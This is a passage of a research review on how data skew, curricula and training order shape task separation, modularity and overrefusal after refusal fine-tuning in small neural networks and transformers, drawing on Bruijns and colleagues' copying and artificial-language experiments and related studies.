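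In nonlinear student networks, specialisation depended mainly on asymmetry between the two units' initial output weights. Earlier work had attributed it to the activation function, because sigmoidal units specialised and ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) did not. Jarvis and colleagues reversed this pattern by changing only the initial weights. They also trained variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Starting with smaller weights in the encoder's early layers and larger ones in its output layer improved a standard disentanglement score, while reconstruction error stayed about the same.

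The initial weights also matter for the second task. A student that spread the first task over both units had no spare unit, and it reused its whole representation for the second task. Even a specialised student reused its whole representation if the second task's output weights started out large and very unequal.

### Rare combinations and missing ones

The theories so far describe how learning unfolds. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) instead ask which representation is optimal once learning is complete. In their model, a layer of units with nonnegative activity encodes several variables, and a linear readout must recover every variable exactly. The optimal code minimizes the sum of average squared activity and a penalty on squared weights. The code is modular, in the unit-level sense, if each unit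 depends on at most one variable.

Under the weight penalty alone, any code in which the variables lie along perpendicular directions would do. The penalty for keeping activity nonnegative favours one variable per unit. A unit that mixes two variables needs a constant added to its activity to keep it from dropping below zero, and the size of that constant depends on which combinations of values occur.

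Two variables, s₁ and s₂, can each be 0 or 1, so their four combinations form the corners of a square. The table compares the average squared activity of two separate units, one for each variable, with the average for a single unit that carries the same amount of both. Each row changes how often both variables are 1 and splits the remaining data equally among the other three corners. In the last column, c is the smallest constant that keeps the activity from going negative, which is 2 if both variables are ever 1 together and 1 otherwise.

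| Examples in which both are 1 | Separate units | Unit for s₁ + s₂ | Unit for c − s₁ − s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.98 |
| Never | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Making a combination rare has a different effect from removing it altogether. Separate units have the lowest penalty whether the corner contains a quarter of the examples or one in a hundred. Once the corner is empty, the constant in the last column falls from 2 to 1, and a mixed unit's penalty is only half that of the separate ones. The mixed unit can't encode both variables by itself, so the best code uses it alongside other units.

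This is an instance of a corollary that Dorrell and colleagues prove: if every pair of variables reaches all its extreme corners, the best code is modular, however unequal the frequencies are. The variables may even be strongly correlated. Their general theorem also covers data with missing corners. The best code is modular if and only if the following holds for every choice of weights w₁, w₂ and so on, apart from the trivial cases in which at most one weight is nonzero:

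(min Σ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

The second sum runs over all pairs of different variables, min is the lowest value in the dataset, and ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the dataset. Each variable is shifted to have mean zero, and its sign is chosen so that its minimum is at least as close to zero as its maximum is.

Frequencies affect the condition by setting the means, and so every minimum measured from the mean, and by setting the correlations ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩. No choice of frequencies can break the condition if all the corners are present, but frequencies can matter if a corner is missing. For example, if the two variables are never 1 together and each is 1 in only 10% of examples, the unit for 1 − s₁ − s₂ uses 0.80 units of energy, while separate units use 0.20 in total. The unit for s₁ + s₂ also uses 0.20, so mixing the variables no longer saves energy.

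The sharp difference between rare and missing combinations also depends on exact recovery. Dorrell and colleagues tested a square with one corner at a probability of 1%. The code was modular when they penalised errors heavily, but it became mixed when they relaxed the penalty, because misrepresenting the rare corner now added less to the loss than encoding it. The table shows a gap of only 0.02 between separate units and the mixed one, which has the lower loss. In networks that tolerate some error, a sufficiently rare combination can behave like a missing one.

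Their experiments with trained networks mostly agree with the theory. One nonlinear network received images with a single lit pixel and was trained to output which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. Removing extreme combinations of these two variables from the training data caused individual units to encode both variables. Correlating the variables while keeping those combinations caused less mixing. In recurrent networks trained to imitate another network, making the extreme combinations rarer reduced modularity more slowly than removing them did.

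In another test, linear recurrent networks tracked their position and their displacement from a reward. The reward could be anywhere in some rooms but was always in one of two places in the rest. Position and displacement stayed in separate units as the share of rooms with only two reward locations rose, and became mixed only when every room had this restriction.

The theorem applies less directly to tasks than to variables. If each training example involves only one of two tasks, the corner in which both are active is empty whatever the proportions of the tasks. The theorem also concerns the best code for a given dataset, regardless of how the network was trained. An even mixture and a schedule that ends on the same even mixture have the same best code, so any difference between them must come from the course of training.

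### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, propose another cause of separation that doesn't involve data proportions. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each with one input and one output. A modular solution would use a separate channel for each function, but gradient descent usually finds one of the far more numerous solutions that mix the inputs in early layers and separate them later.

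During training, random noise was added to each unit's activity, with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the activity. With α = 0, the noise was equally strong for all units and no modules appeared. With α = 1 or 2, more active units were noisier, and the connections formed four groups.

For a network with one hidden layer, the noise increases the expected error by

σ² × Σ (outgoing weight)² × |h|^α

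where σ² sets the overall noise level. If α = 0, the activity drops out and only a penalty on squared weights remains, equivalent to ordinary weight decay. Rotating the code leaves that penalty unchanged, so mixing costs nothing. If α is above 0, a unit that is active for irrelevant reasons adds noise to every output it feeds. A mixed network relies on irrelevant signals cancelling each other, and noise makes the cancellation inexact.

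Qian and colleagues still got modules when they replaced the noise with a penalty of this form. Saturating functions such as tanh weakened the effect, and a linear network with α = 2 formed no modules. However, a linear network with α = 1 did separate the inputs when only one input was active per example. This setup resembles training on one task at a time, although all four inputs followed the same function.

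Dropout works like noise with α = 2, because dropping a unit with activity h with probability p causes an average squared disturbance of ph². Dropout at 5% also produced modular connections in their networks. Bruijns and colleagues used 10% dropout under both mixtures, so dropout alone can't explain why the tasks separated under only one.

Separation by this route needs a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input has no effect. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number required grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of independent functions and m is the number of points needed to cover one input. With m = 10, two functions need about 200 examples and four need about 40,000. Their simulations showed the same exponential growth. These drew all inputs uniformly and did not test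 skewed data, but a task with few examples might fall below the required number, in which case skew would hinder separation.

### What this adds up to for skewed data

Together, the theories predict that constant skew does little except delay learning of the rarer task, with the time to learn it roughly inversely proportional to its share of the data. The two tasks may end up in separate units, but the causes of that separation (unequal initial weights, a penalty on activity, noise that grows with activity) are just as effective when the data is balanced. Skew should make separation less likely if it is extreme enough to make some combinations negligible or to leave too few examples of a task.

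Changing the data mix during training is more likely to produce separate circuits than a fixed imbalance, because the network can learn one task before it starts learning the other. Separation then requires that the first task leave part of the network unused and that the second be different enough to use that part. None of the theories implies that imbalanced data is enough to separate tasks, or that balanced data must merge them.

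Transformers also violate many of the assumptions behind these predictions. In Bruijns and colleagues' experiment, the two tasks share their inputs and outputs, and the same string can require either answer depending on the worked examples before it. A linear network can't switch between answers in this way. Lee and colleagues' student networks could, but only because each task had its own output weights and the researchers selected which weights to use.

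The learning-time formula also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas Bruijns and colleagues used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Weights that serve mainly a rare task have small gradients, so AdamW gives them relatively larger steps. This should shrink the ninefold gap in learning time at 90:10. The theory of Jarvis and colleagues also requires weight imbalance to stay constant during training, which it doesn't under AdamW.

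The conditions of the range theorem hold only loosely. The feed-forward units use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output can dip slightly below zero, and residual stream values can have either sign. Training penalises large weights but not large activity. Layer normalisation also rescales the stream before each block, which weakens any link between a signal's size and the penalty on it.

Most of these theories assume either unlimited fresh examples or a dataset whose patterns the network only has to reproduce. Bruijns and colleagues reused the same 20,000 sequences in every epoch, so a network could lower its loss by memorising them without learning either copying rule. Most of their networks trained on balanced data seem to have done this.

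## The direct test: two copying tasks under even and uneven schedules

In the first experiment of Bruijns and colleagues, a small transformer has to copy one symbol from a string of five. In the copy-first task the right answer is the first symbol, and in the copy-last task it is the last. The input never names the task, so the network has to infer it from four worked examples that come before the question. One sequence of each kind looks like this:

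Copy-first: kqzbn:k fhdsi:f owrxc:o vutpl:v jaegm: (answer: j)

Copy-last: oebmq:q ucpiv:v nrdsa:a ywhpz:z gxlkt: (answer: t)

The letters stand for 50 different symbols, which the researchers drew at random. A network that ignored the worked examples could still be right about half the time by learning that the answer is always at one end or the other of the final string.

The network has two layers with four attention heads each, and roughly 400,000 weights in total. The researchers also tried a single-layer network, but it could not learn the task.

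The uneven schedule described earlier began with 90% copy-last sequences and ended with 50%. The comparison networks trained on a 50:50 mixture for all 120 epochs. The number of seeds per schedule is 100 in the paper's main text but 30 in an appendix.

### Which networks learned both tasks

By the end of training, all 100 networks on the uneven schedule answered at least 90% of new sequences correctly on both tasks. Only 22 of the 100 networks on the even schedule did. The other 78 soon reached 50% accuracy and stayed there, dividing their probability about equally between the two ends of the string. Their training loss kept falling, apparently because they memorised the training sequences.

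Early in training, the networks on the uneven schedule gave most of their probability to the last symbol, even when the worked examples called for the first. They learned to tell the tasks apart later. Copy-last might be easier to start with, because the last symbol comes right before the colon where the network has to answer. But when the researchers reversed the schedule so that copy-first came early, all 30 networks learned both tasks.

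Memorisation can't be the only reason even training failed so often. In another version of the experiment, the networks received 20,000 new sequences every epoch, so they had no fixed set to memorise. On the uneven schedule, 19 of 20 networks learned both tasks, but none of the 20 trained on the even mixture did. The evenly trained networks thus did worse when they could not memorise, and Bruijns and colleagues suggest that partly memorising the data may help a network find the general solution. Consistent with this, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repeating examples during training made in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the input) emerge about twice as fast, though with a risk of overfitting. Alternatively, the evenly trained networks may have needed more than 120 epochs on fresh data.

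Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for learning one task at a time. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, they trained transformers to continue sequences in which a fixed rule produces each number from the previous two, such as by adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 127. The network had to infer from the sequence which of several rules applied. With two rules and a tenth of the numbers hidden, networks that trained on both rules together failed to generalise within 1,200 epochs, while networks that learned one rule before training on both reached more than 98% accuracy. With no numbers hidden, networks trained on all the rules together never learned more than four, but four-layer networks learned ten when the researchers added them one by one.

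Joint training worked much better when the input included a tag identifying the rule. With the tag, two-layer networks learned ten rules together and four-layer networks learned twenty. This suggests that the hard part of joint training is inferring which task applies. The copying networks also have to make this inference.

### Where each task runs

For the circuit analyses, Bruijns and colleagues kept only the networks with at least 90% accuracy on both tasks. They then applied mean ablation to the second-layer attention block, taking the average over a test set split evenly between the tasks. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

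| Training schedule | Copy-first without the block | Copy-last without the block |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 2.06% | 99.1% |
| Even | 51.9% | 42.9% |

Average accuracy with the block in place was above 98% on each task under both schedules. The specialisation score, which compares the losses on the two tasks, is therefore about 1 for this block after uneven training and about −0.08 after even training.

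Direct logit attribution showed a similar division. In the unevenly trained networks, the second attention block contributed mostly to the right answer on copy-first, and the second feed-forward block mostly to the right answer on copy-last. In the evenly trained networks, the attention block contributed strongly to both tasks and the feed-forward block added almost nothing.

The ablation result has two possible explanations, however. The ablated network's 2% accuracy on copy-first could come from choosing at random among 50 symbols. It could also come from always copying the last symbol, because the first and last symbols are the same in one string out of 50. If the network always copies the last symbol, as it first learned to do, its 99.1% accuracy on copy-last doesn't mean that it can still recognise copy-last sequences.

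The figures for even training also fit this explanation. The two accuracies add up to about 95%, as they would if the ablated networks nearly always answered with one end of the string but did not use the worked examples. The second attention block may therefore supply the information about which task applies under both schedules. Without it, networks trained on the uneven schedule copy the last symbol, while those trained on the even schedule choose unreliably between the two ends.

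### What the patching results add

Activation patching helps trace the routes in more detail. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a query vector at the current position with that position's key vector, and the value vectors hold what it copies. Bruijns and colleagues restored the second layer's queries, keys, values and feed-forward input, one at a time, in corrupted prompts whose worked examples indicated the wrong task. The table gives the average recovery for each patch.

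| Restored part | Uneven, copy-first | Uneven, copy-last | Even, copy-first | Even, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Values | 19.7% | 19.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Feed-forward input | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the evenly trained networks, the keys are enough to recover both tasks. Keys affect where a head reads from, so the same block probably fetches the symbol from either end of the string, depending on the task. In the unevenly trained networks, copy-first recovers best through the keys and copy-last through the feed-forward block, but each also recovers partly through the other route.

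Recovery varied widely among the networks trained on the uneven schedule. Its standard deviation across seeds was 34 percentage points for copy-last after restoring the keys, and 37 points for copy-first after restoring the feed-forward input. No standard deviation for the evenly trained networks was above 0.6 points. The uneven schedule seems to have produced a range of solutions, some with much more overlap between the tasks than others, while the successful evenly trained networks all learned nearly the same one.

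Restoring the keys and values together fully recovers both tasks under either schedule. This is surprising for copy-last after uneven training, because that task survived removing the attention block. But restoring the queries has no effect, so restoring the keys and values is in practice the same as restoring the block's whole output. The feed-forward block receives that output through the residual stream, so the patch repairs both routes.

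Bruijns and colleagues explain that the attention block is sufficient for copy-last but not necessary. In their account, first-layer attention has already written the copy-last answer into the stream, where the second feed-forward block can use it. They therefore claim only "primary routing" and accept that both blocks retain some capacity for either task.

The feed-forward patch restores everything the block reads, including what the second attention block has just written. The 89.3% recovery therefore shows that the feed-forward block can produce the copy-last answer when it has the right input, but not that it can identify the task without the attention block. The information about the task probably passes through attention, because clean keys and values recover every answer even though the rest of the activity still comes from the corrupted prompt.

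The evidence is therefore compatible with a simpler arrangement than two independent circuits. Copying the last symbol may be the network's default, which the second attention block overrides when the worked examples show the first symbol being copied. Damaging the override would then stop copy-first and spare copy-last, so the tasks would be separable in only one direction. Showing independence in the other direction would require an ablation that stops copy-last and spares copy-first. The paper's main comparison reports ablation accuracies only for the attention blocks, so it doesn't include one.

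### Task information in the residual stream

After uneven training, a linear probe on the later parts of the network could reliably detect which task the network was performing, and the activity for the two tasks was nearly perpendicular (cosine around 0). After even training, linear probes detected no strong sign of the task anywhere in the network, and the cosine was close to 1.

The evenly trained networks must use information about the task, because they give different answers to the same question. But once the attention block has retrieved the right symbol, the network no longer needs that information. The activity at the answer position may contain little more than the symbol, in the same form for both tasks.

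Training evenly on two tasks does not always have this effect. Chen and colleagues probed two-layer networks trained on two number rules together, and could identify the rule very well from second-layer activity. Those networks have to do different arithmetic for each rule, whereas the copying networks only have to fetch a symbol from a different place. Whether a network keeps a readable task label may depend on how it has to use that label.

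### Training the networks to refuse one task

Bruijns and colleagues then trained the networks to refuse one task and keep performing the other, as a simple model of safety training. They replaced the answers for the refused task with a special refusal symbol and left the answers for the kept task unchanged. This fine-tuning ran for three epochs on 20,000 new sequences, 90% from the refused task and 10% from the kept task, with a learning rate one-thirtieth of the original.

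Networks from both schedules learned to refuse the right task. Those from the uneven schedule rarely refused the kept task at any point in fine-tuning, whichever task that was. The evenly trained networks refused many sequences of the kept task early in fine-tuning, and their accuracy on it dropped, but both problems were temporary. The 10% of kept-task sequences in the fine-tuning data let the networks correct the mistake, so this experiment doesn't show how long overrefusal would last without those sequences.

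To find out which parts produced the refusals, the researchers copied activity from a run on the refused task into a run on the kept task. In the evenly trained networks, the keys of the second attention block were enough to trigger refusal. In the unevenly trained networks, the keys, the values and the feed-forward block all contributed. Both kinds of network refused using the parts that had mattered most for the original tasks, which supports the researchers' view that fine-tuning builds on existing circuits.

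Separate circuits may not be the only reason the uneven schedule reduced overrefusal. The unevenly trained networks also began fine-tuning with a clear linear signal for the task in the residual stream, and a small change to the weights could link that signal to the refusal symbol. The evenly trained networks lacked such a signal and may have had to develop one first, refusing both tasks in the meantime. Their cosine fell gradually during fine-tuning, which fits this explanation. Separate circuits and a readable task signal appeared together in this experiment, so we can't tell which of them protected the kept task.

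### Other settings and the link with overrefusal

The researchers repeated the experiment, changing one setting at a time: the learning rate, the batch size, the weight decay, the width of the network or the initial proportions of the tasks. They trained ten seeds per setting and did the same with four-layer networks. The uneven schedule led to generalisation in a much wider range of settings. The even schedule also did so consistently in a few settings, especially at certain learning rates.

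Some of the evenly trained networks in this sweep developed specialised components anyway, and those networks overrefused less. An uneven schedule is therefore not necessary for specialisation, even on these two tasks. These networks also strengthen the case that internal organisation affects overrefusal, because they showed the benefit without the uneven schedule.

Bruijns and colleagues measured specialisation in each run by adding up how much more each component's removal harmed one task than the other. They compared this total with the run's highest rate of overrefusal during fine-tuning. The correlation was −0.70 in two-layer networks and −0.21 in four-layer networks. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with specialisation accounts for about 49% of the variation in overrefusal with two layers and 4% with four.

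Even the stronger correlation calls for some caution, because it combines runs from all the schedules. Part of it reflects the main result, that networks from the uneven schedule tend to be more specialised and to overrefuse less. The much weaker correlation in four-layer networks could mean that specialisation matters less in deeper networks, or that the measure works less well there, since a deeper network has more ways to compensate for a missing component.

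### How far the comparison can be trusted

The circuit comparison includes every network trained on the uneven schedule but only the 22% of evenly trained networks that succeeded, which may not be typical of what even training would eventually produce. If an even mixture takes longer to produce separate circuits than a shared pathway, networks developing separate circuits would still have been at 50% accuracy when training stopped at epoch 120, and the researchers would have excluded them. The settings where even training reliably worked offer a fairer comparison, because few networks are excluded. Evenly trained networks still specialised only occasionally in the sweep, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

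The choice of tasks also limits how far the result generalizes. Copy-first and copy-last conflict by design, since almost every string has a different answer under each. A network can therefore naturally learn one answer as a default and the other as an exception. Two tasks that share no inputs, such as translation and arithmetic, would not create that situation.

Networks can also separate conflicting tasks without an uneven schedule. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an even mix of two rules, with a cue in the input showing which applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of the question's token in the prompt and copy the token that followed it. The other was to ignore the prompt and give an answer memorised during training. In six trained models, ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups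 of components.

Two differences from the copying experiment could explain this result. With the cue, the network didn't have to infer the task, and the two rules require different kinds of computation, one based on the prompt and the other on memory. Copy-first and copy-last are so similar that one attention block can easily do both. The shared pathway that Bruijns and colleagues found may therefore be typical of even training only when the tasks are closely related.

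The network's small size is a further limit, because a network of 400,000 weights has few ways to arrange two tasks. The closest evidence from language models comes from Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), who kept the pretraining data fixed but introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of the training text or after 60%. Models that received it earlier were generally more robust and did not refuse harmless requests more often. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in these models. The timing of data can thus affect a language model's representations, but this is not evidence of separate circuits.

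The uneven schedule changes both the order of the data and the totals, so either could have caused the separation. A small control with a constant 15:85 mixture also led to generalisation and less overrefusal, so gradually changing the proportions isn't necessary for those two effects.

A study that shares two authors with the copying experiment kept the totals equal across schedules. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small feedforward networks to classify eight patterns, six that followed a simple rule and two exceptions. Every network saw 240 examples, a quarter of them exceptions. The share of networks that learned both the rule and the exceptions was 51.4% when exceptions became more frequent during training, 41.3% when their frequency stayed constant and 29.2% when it decreased. Order alone can therefore change what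 a network learns. Starting with the rule also helped the networks develop higher-dimensional representations, but the researchers did not test whether the rule and the exceptions depended on separate circuits.

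## Is it the proportion or the order of the data that matters?

The uneven copying schedule changed both the order of the tasks and the total amount of data for each. To find out which change separated the tasks, researchers could keep an unequal mixture fixed throughout training, or match the totals and vary only the order.

### Constant skew in the copying task

Bruijns and colleagues trained five networks on a constant mixture of 15% copy-first and 85% copy-last sequences, and five more on the opposite mixture. All ten reached more than 90% accuracy on both tasks, but they took longer than networks trained on the changing schedule. The ten networks also overrefused less than evenly trained networks.

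These networks learned the rarer task from only 18 epochs' worth of examples (15% of 120 epochs). The changing schedule supplies 40 epochs' worth of its rarer task, and an even mixture supplies 60 of each task. Most networks trained on the even mixture still never learned to tell the tasks apart, so a shortage of examples can't be the reason they failed.

However, keeping the proportions fixed during training does not remove the effect of order. A network usually learns the more common task first, as the theory of learning times predicts, so it still learns the tasks one after the other from a fixed 15:85 mixture. Bruijns and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. Their control therefore can't separate the effect of having more examples of one task from the effect of learning that task first.

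It also doesn't show whether the tasks ended up in separate circuits, because the researchers report no ablation, patching or probing for these ten networks. The reduced overrefusal isn't enough to show this, because a clear task signal in the residual stream could also have caused it. This gap matters because any shuffled dataset with more of one task than another has constant skew.

### Rules in an artificial language

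In their second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues matched the totals. They trained four-layer transformers on short profiles of invented people. Each profile gives five of nine features, such as name, job, city and pet, in any order, and each feature has four possible values. Five rules restrict the combinations. For example, a person who plays tennis must live in Sydney, and one who likes pop music must live in Chicago. The pop music rule takes priority, so a tennis player who likes pop must live in Chicago.

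The training set contained 400 sentences that followed a rule, 400 that broke one and 400 to which no rule applied. On the uneven schedule, the share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% over 800 epochs, while in the comparison condition it stayed at 40%. All networks were then fine-tuned for 200 epochs without rule-breaking sentences. Each schedule was run with 20 seeds.

When the networks wrote sentences freely, they broke the rules about as often as their current training data did. After fine-tuning, networks from both schedules almost never broke the rules. A more demanding test used 250 new prompts, each triggering one rule and stopping just before the word it determines. If people named Bob must be builders, for instance, the prompt describes someone named Bob and ends with "works as a". Before fine-tuning, networks from both schedules gave similar probabilities to rule-breaking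 answers. After fine-tuning, those probabilities were significantly lower in networks from the rising schedule.

Recent exposure to good data can't explain this advantage, because the rising schedule ended with the highest share of rule-breaking sentences. The advantage persisted when the researchers increased the number of rules from 5 to 40 along with the size of the dataset, and when they used networks with one or eight layers.

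To find out how the networks applied the rules, the researchers measured attention from the last position in the prompt to the word that triggers the rule, such as "Bob". In the first layer, this attention was stronger after the rising schedule. They then set this attention weight to zero and scaled up the others so the total stayed 1. For example, weights of 0.6 on "Bob" and 0.3 and 0.1 on two other words would become 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

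This ablation made rule-breaking answers more likely, though the answers remained grammatical. The effect was largest in the early layers, and in the first layer it was larger after the rising schedule. Activation patching gave a similar result. The researchers copied the first attention block's output at the last position from a prompt about Bob into one about Alice, to whom no rule applied. This made the network more likely to answer "builder", especially after the rising schedule.

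Bruijns and colleagues conclude that the rising schedule concentrates rule processing in the first layer, while the constant mixture spreads it over several layers. The ablation result needs some caution, because a network that follows the rules more reliably before ablation has more room to get worse, which could explain some of the larger increase in errors. The finding of stronger attention in the first layer does not have this problem.

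Even if the conclusion is right, it only establishes where one computation happens. It does not show that rule-following and rule-breaking depend on separate circuits, as a double dissociation would. The network's answers stayed grammatical after the ablation, but the researchers removed only one connection to one word, and the network may not need that word for grammar.

The first layer's attention weights approach their final values earlier than those of later layers under both schedules. On the rising schedule, most of the data still follows the rules during this early period, which the researchers offer as another possible reason the first layer encodes the rules so strongly.

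### The same schedule in reverse

Three more schedules tested whether the unevenness itself was responsible. The table shows, for all five schedules, how likely the networks were to break a rule on the targeted prompts after fine-tuning.

| Share of rule-breaking sentences | Average share | Rule-breaking after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5% to 80% | 40% | Low |
| Constant 40% | 40% | Higher than on the rising schedule |
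| Falls from 80% to 5% | 40% | As high as with a constant 80% |
| Constant 5% | 5% | About as low as on the rising schedule |
| Constant 80% | 80% | High |

The falling schedule is as uneven as the rising one and has the same totals, yet it did as badly as a constant high share of rule-breaking data. Just before fine-tuning, its networks followed the rules better than those from the rising schedule, but fine-tuning improved them less. A constant 5% share of rule-breaking data worked about as well as the rising schedule, which contains eight times as much of it overall.

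Unevenness therefore can't be what made the networks follow the rules more reliably. In both successful schedules, early training consisted mostly of sentences that did not break the rules. Bruijns and colleagues likewise conclude that later training and fine-tuning do not easily reverse the effects of early training. They ran the attention analyses only for the rising schedule and the constant 40% mixture, so it is unknown how the falling schedule affected the networks' internal organisation.

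In the copying experiment, by contrast, the uneven schedule worked in both directions. This may be because each copying task has a consistent rule, so a network can start with either. Rule-breaking sentences teach the network little about how a person's name and job are related, because if the name requires the job of builder, a rule-breaking sentence can give any of three other jobs.

If this is right, the cause is an early period in which one consistent pattern dominates, and "imbalance" is a misleading name for it. A constant skew of 15:85 could provide such a period, and so could a schedule that shows one pattern more often early on but both equally often overall. A direct test would be to train copying networks on a mixture that moves from 90:10 to 10:90, then measure their circuits.

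### One task at a time

Blocked training presents all of one task before any of the other, while interleaved training mixes the tasks at random. If both include the same amount of each task, comparing them isolates the effect of order.

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison with about 200 people in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*. Participants learned by trial and error which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. In one garden, success depended on how leafy the tree was, and in the other, on how branchy it was. Every participant had 200 training trials per garden. One group finished one garden before starting the other, a second switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every 2 trials, and a fourth had them in random order. All four groups then took a test on new trees, with the gardens in random order and no feedback.

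The group that had switched gardens only once did best, beating the random-order group by about half a standard deviation. It did better even on test trials that came right after a switch. To infer what participants had learned, Flesch and colleagues tested whether their choices fitted two boundaries, one for leafiness and one for branchiness, or a single diagonal boundary that combined the two features and ignored which garden it was. Two boundaries fitted better in every group, but their advantage was greatest after blocked training.

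Test accuracy no longer differed between the groups when the researchers changed each rule to depend on a mixture of leafiness and branchiness, which is hard to put into words. The blocked group still showed more evidence of two separate boundaries, but it also made more random errors, which cancelled out the gain.

Convolutional networks trained on the same trees did the opposite. They quickly mastered both gardens with interleaved training, but with blocked training their performance dropped to chance after each switch, and activity in the deeper layers came to reflect only the most recent task. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the network learned from an earlier one. Pretraining the networks to compress and reconstruct pictures of trees reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate it.

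Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, examined why order has such different effects. They trained a network with one hidden layer to judge either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob, with an input signal that indicated the task. After interleaved training, the network performed both tasks perfectly. About 20% of its hidden units were specialised for one task, and it represented the tasks along perpendicular directions. After blocked training, it had no specialised units and treated the first task as if it were the second.

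The order matters because it affects whether the network needs the task signal. Suppose a hidden unit receives 1 from the image, plus 2 if the signal indicates task A or −2 if it indicates task B. In task A the total is 3, which the unit passes on. In task B the total is −1, so a ReLU unit outputs zero. Connections from the task signal with opposite signs therefore reserve the unit for task A. Interleaved training produces such connections because the network needs the signal to choose between the tasks. Within a block, the signal never changes, so the network can do without it.

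When the researchers set these connections by hand, blocked training no longer caused forgetting. They could also obtain them by alternating gradient descent with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. This solution required careful tuning, and longer blocks brought back some forgetting. To imitate people's difficulty with interleaved training, the researchers also made the task signal carry over from earlier trials:

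signal now = (1 − α) × current task + α × previous signal

When α = 0.5, switching to task B after a long run of task A leaves the signal halfway between the two. A network with both changes learned better from blocked than from interleaved training, as people do. Blocked training can therefore keep tasks separate if something links each task's signal to its own units, but standard gradient descent did not create that link.

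Forgetting under blocked training also occurs outside these visual tasks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network that learned categories by changing its weights also did better with interleaved training, whether or not the categories followed a simple rule. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* found interference under blocked training in models that did not keep separate knowledge for different story settings. According to the 2022 review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, networks forget less if training restricts the weight changes for a new task to an independent subspace of the network's activity.

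*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that interleaving itself can produce modularity. The researchers trained networks with 100 hidden units on an equal mixture of the two blob tasks. When the initial weights were small, up to about 60% of the units responded in only one task. Removing the units for one task impaired performance on that task but not on the other. Removing all the specialised units reduced accuracy to about 70%, while removing the unspecialised ones had no effect. Networks with large initial weights did not divide their units by task in this way.

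Even training therefore produced separate units here, probably because these networks, unlike the copying networks, did not have to infer the task.

Flesch and colleagues also scanned the brains of 31 people who had learned the tree tasks mainly in blocks. In frontal and parietal areas, activity for the two tasks lay along perpendicular directions, much as in the networks trained on interleaved data. The study had no group with interleaved training, so it can't show that blocking caused this arrangement in people.

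The copying schedule also differed from blocked training in always including both tasks, which may be crucial. The copying network could learn one task first, but its training always gave some incentive to distinguish the two, and it never went through a long period without one task, during which it could have forgotten that task. Sequential learning may help only under these conditions. In the earlier teacher-student experiments, networks did end up with separate units after a complete switch between unrelated tasks, but they had separate output weights for each task.

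### Order within a single sequence

A transformer can also learn from the order of examples within its input. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, kept the examples and the weight of each task in the loss the same, and changed only how they grouped the examples into sequences. Their eight-layer transformers had to calculate

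y = b^(a^x) mod P

where mod P means the remainder after division by P, and P was 59 in the main experiments. The numbers a and b stayed the same within a sequence, and the network had to infer them from examples.

The calculation has two steps. The network can first find the remainder of a^x after division by P − 1, then raise b to that power and take the remainder after division by P. With P = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2, the first step gives 9 mod 6 = 3 and the second gives 125 mod 7 = 6.

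In the curriculum condition, each sequence contained examples of a^x mod P, then examples of b^x mod P, then examples of the combined task. A 10-10-4 sequence, for instance, had ten examples of each simple task and four of the combined one. In the control condition, each sequence contained only one kind of task. The combined task made up a third of the loss in both conditions.

Both kinds of network became fairly accurate on new pairs of a and b, but those trained with the curriculum made fewer errors. They could often answer the first combined question in a sequence before seeing any combined example. Linear probes could decode the result of the first step and the value of b from the curriculum networks' activity during the combined task, most clearly in the middle layers. The same values were much harder to decode from the control networks.

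Lee and colleagues then gave the networks sequences in which the simple examples used different values of a and b from the combined ones. Networks trained on 10-10-4 or 8-8-8 sequences failed, and more combined examples did not help. These networks evidently relied on what they had inferred from the simple tasks.

Block lengths affected both the order in which networks learned the tasks and how they solved the combined task. With 10-10-4 sequences, networks learned the simple tasks first and used them throughout the combined block. With 4-4-16 sequences, they learned to solve the combined task from its own examples before they learned the simple tasks. They later used the simple tasks mainly for the first combined question, which had no combined examples before it. The combined task made up one third of the loss in both cases, so the arrangement of examples can change what a network computes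 even when each task's weight stays the same.

The experiment used only two data seeds, and the probes detected what information was present but not which components used it. The result also differs from the separation in the copying networks, because the curriculum made the steps of a calculation easier to distinguish by encouraging the network to reuse information from the simple tasks in the combined one. Damage to the parts that infer a or b would probably harm both the simple and the combined tasks, so clearer internal steps don't necessarily mean more separate circuits for each task.

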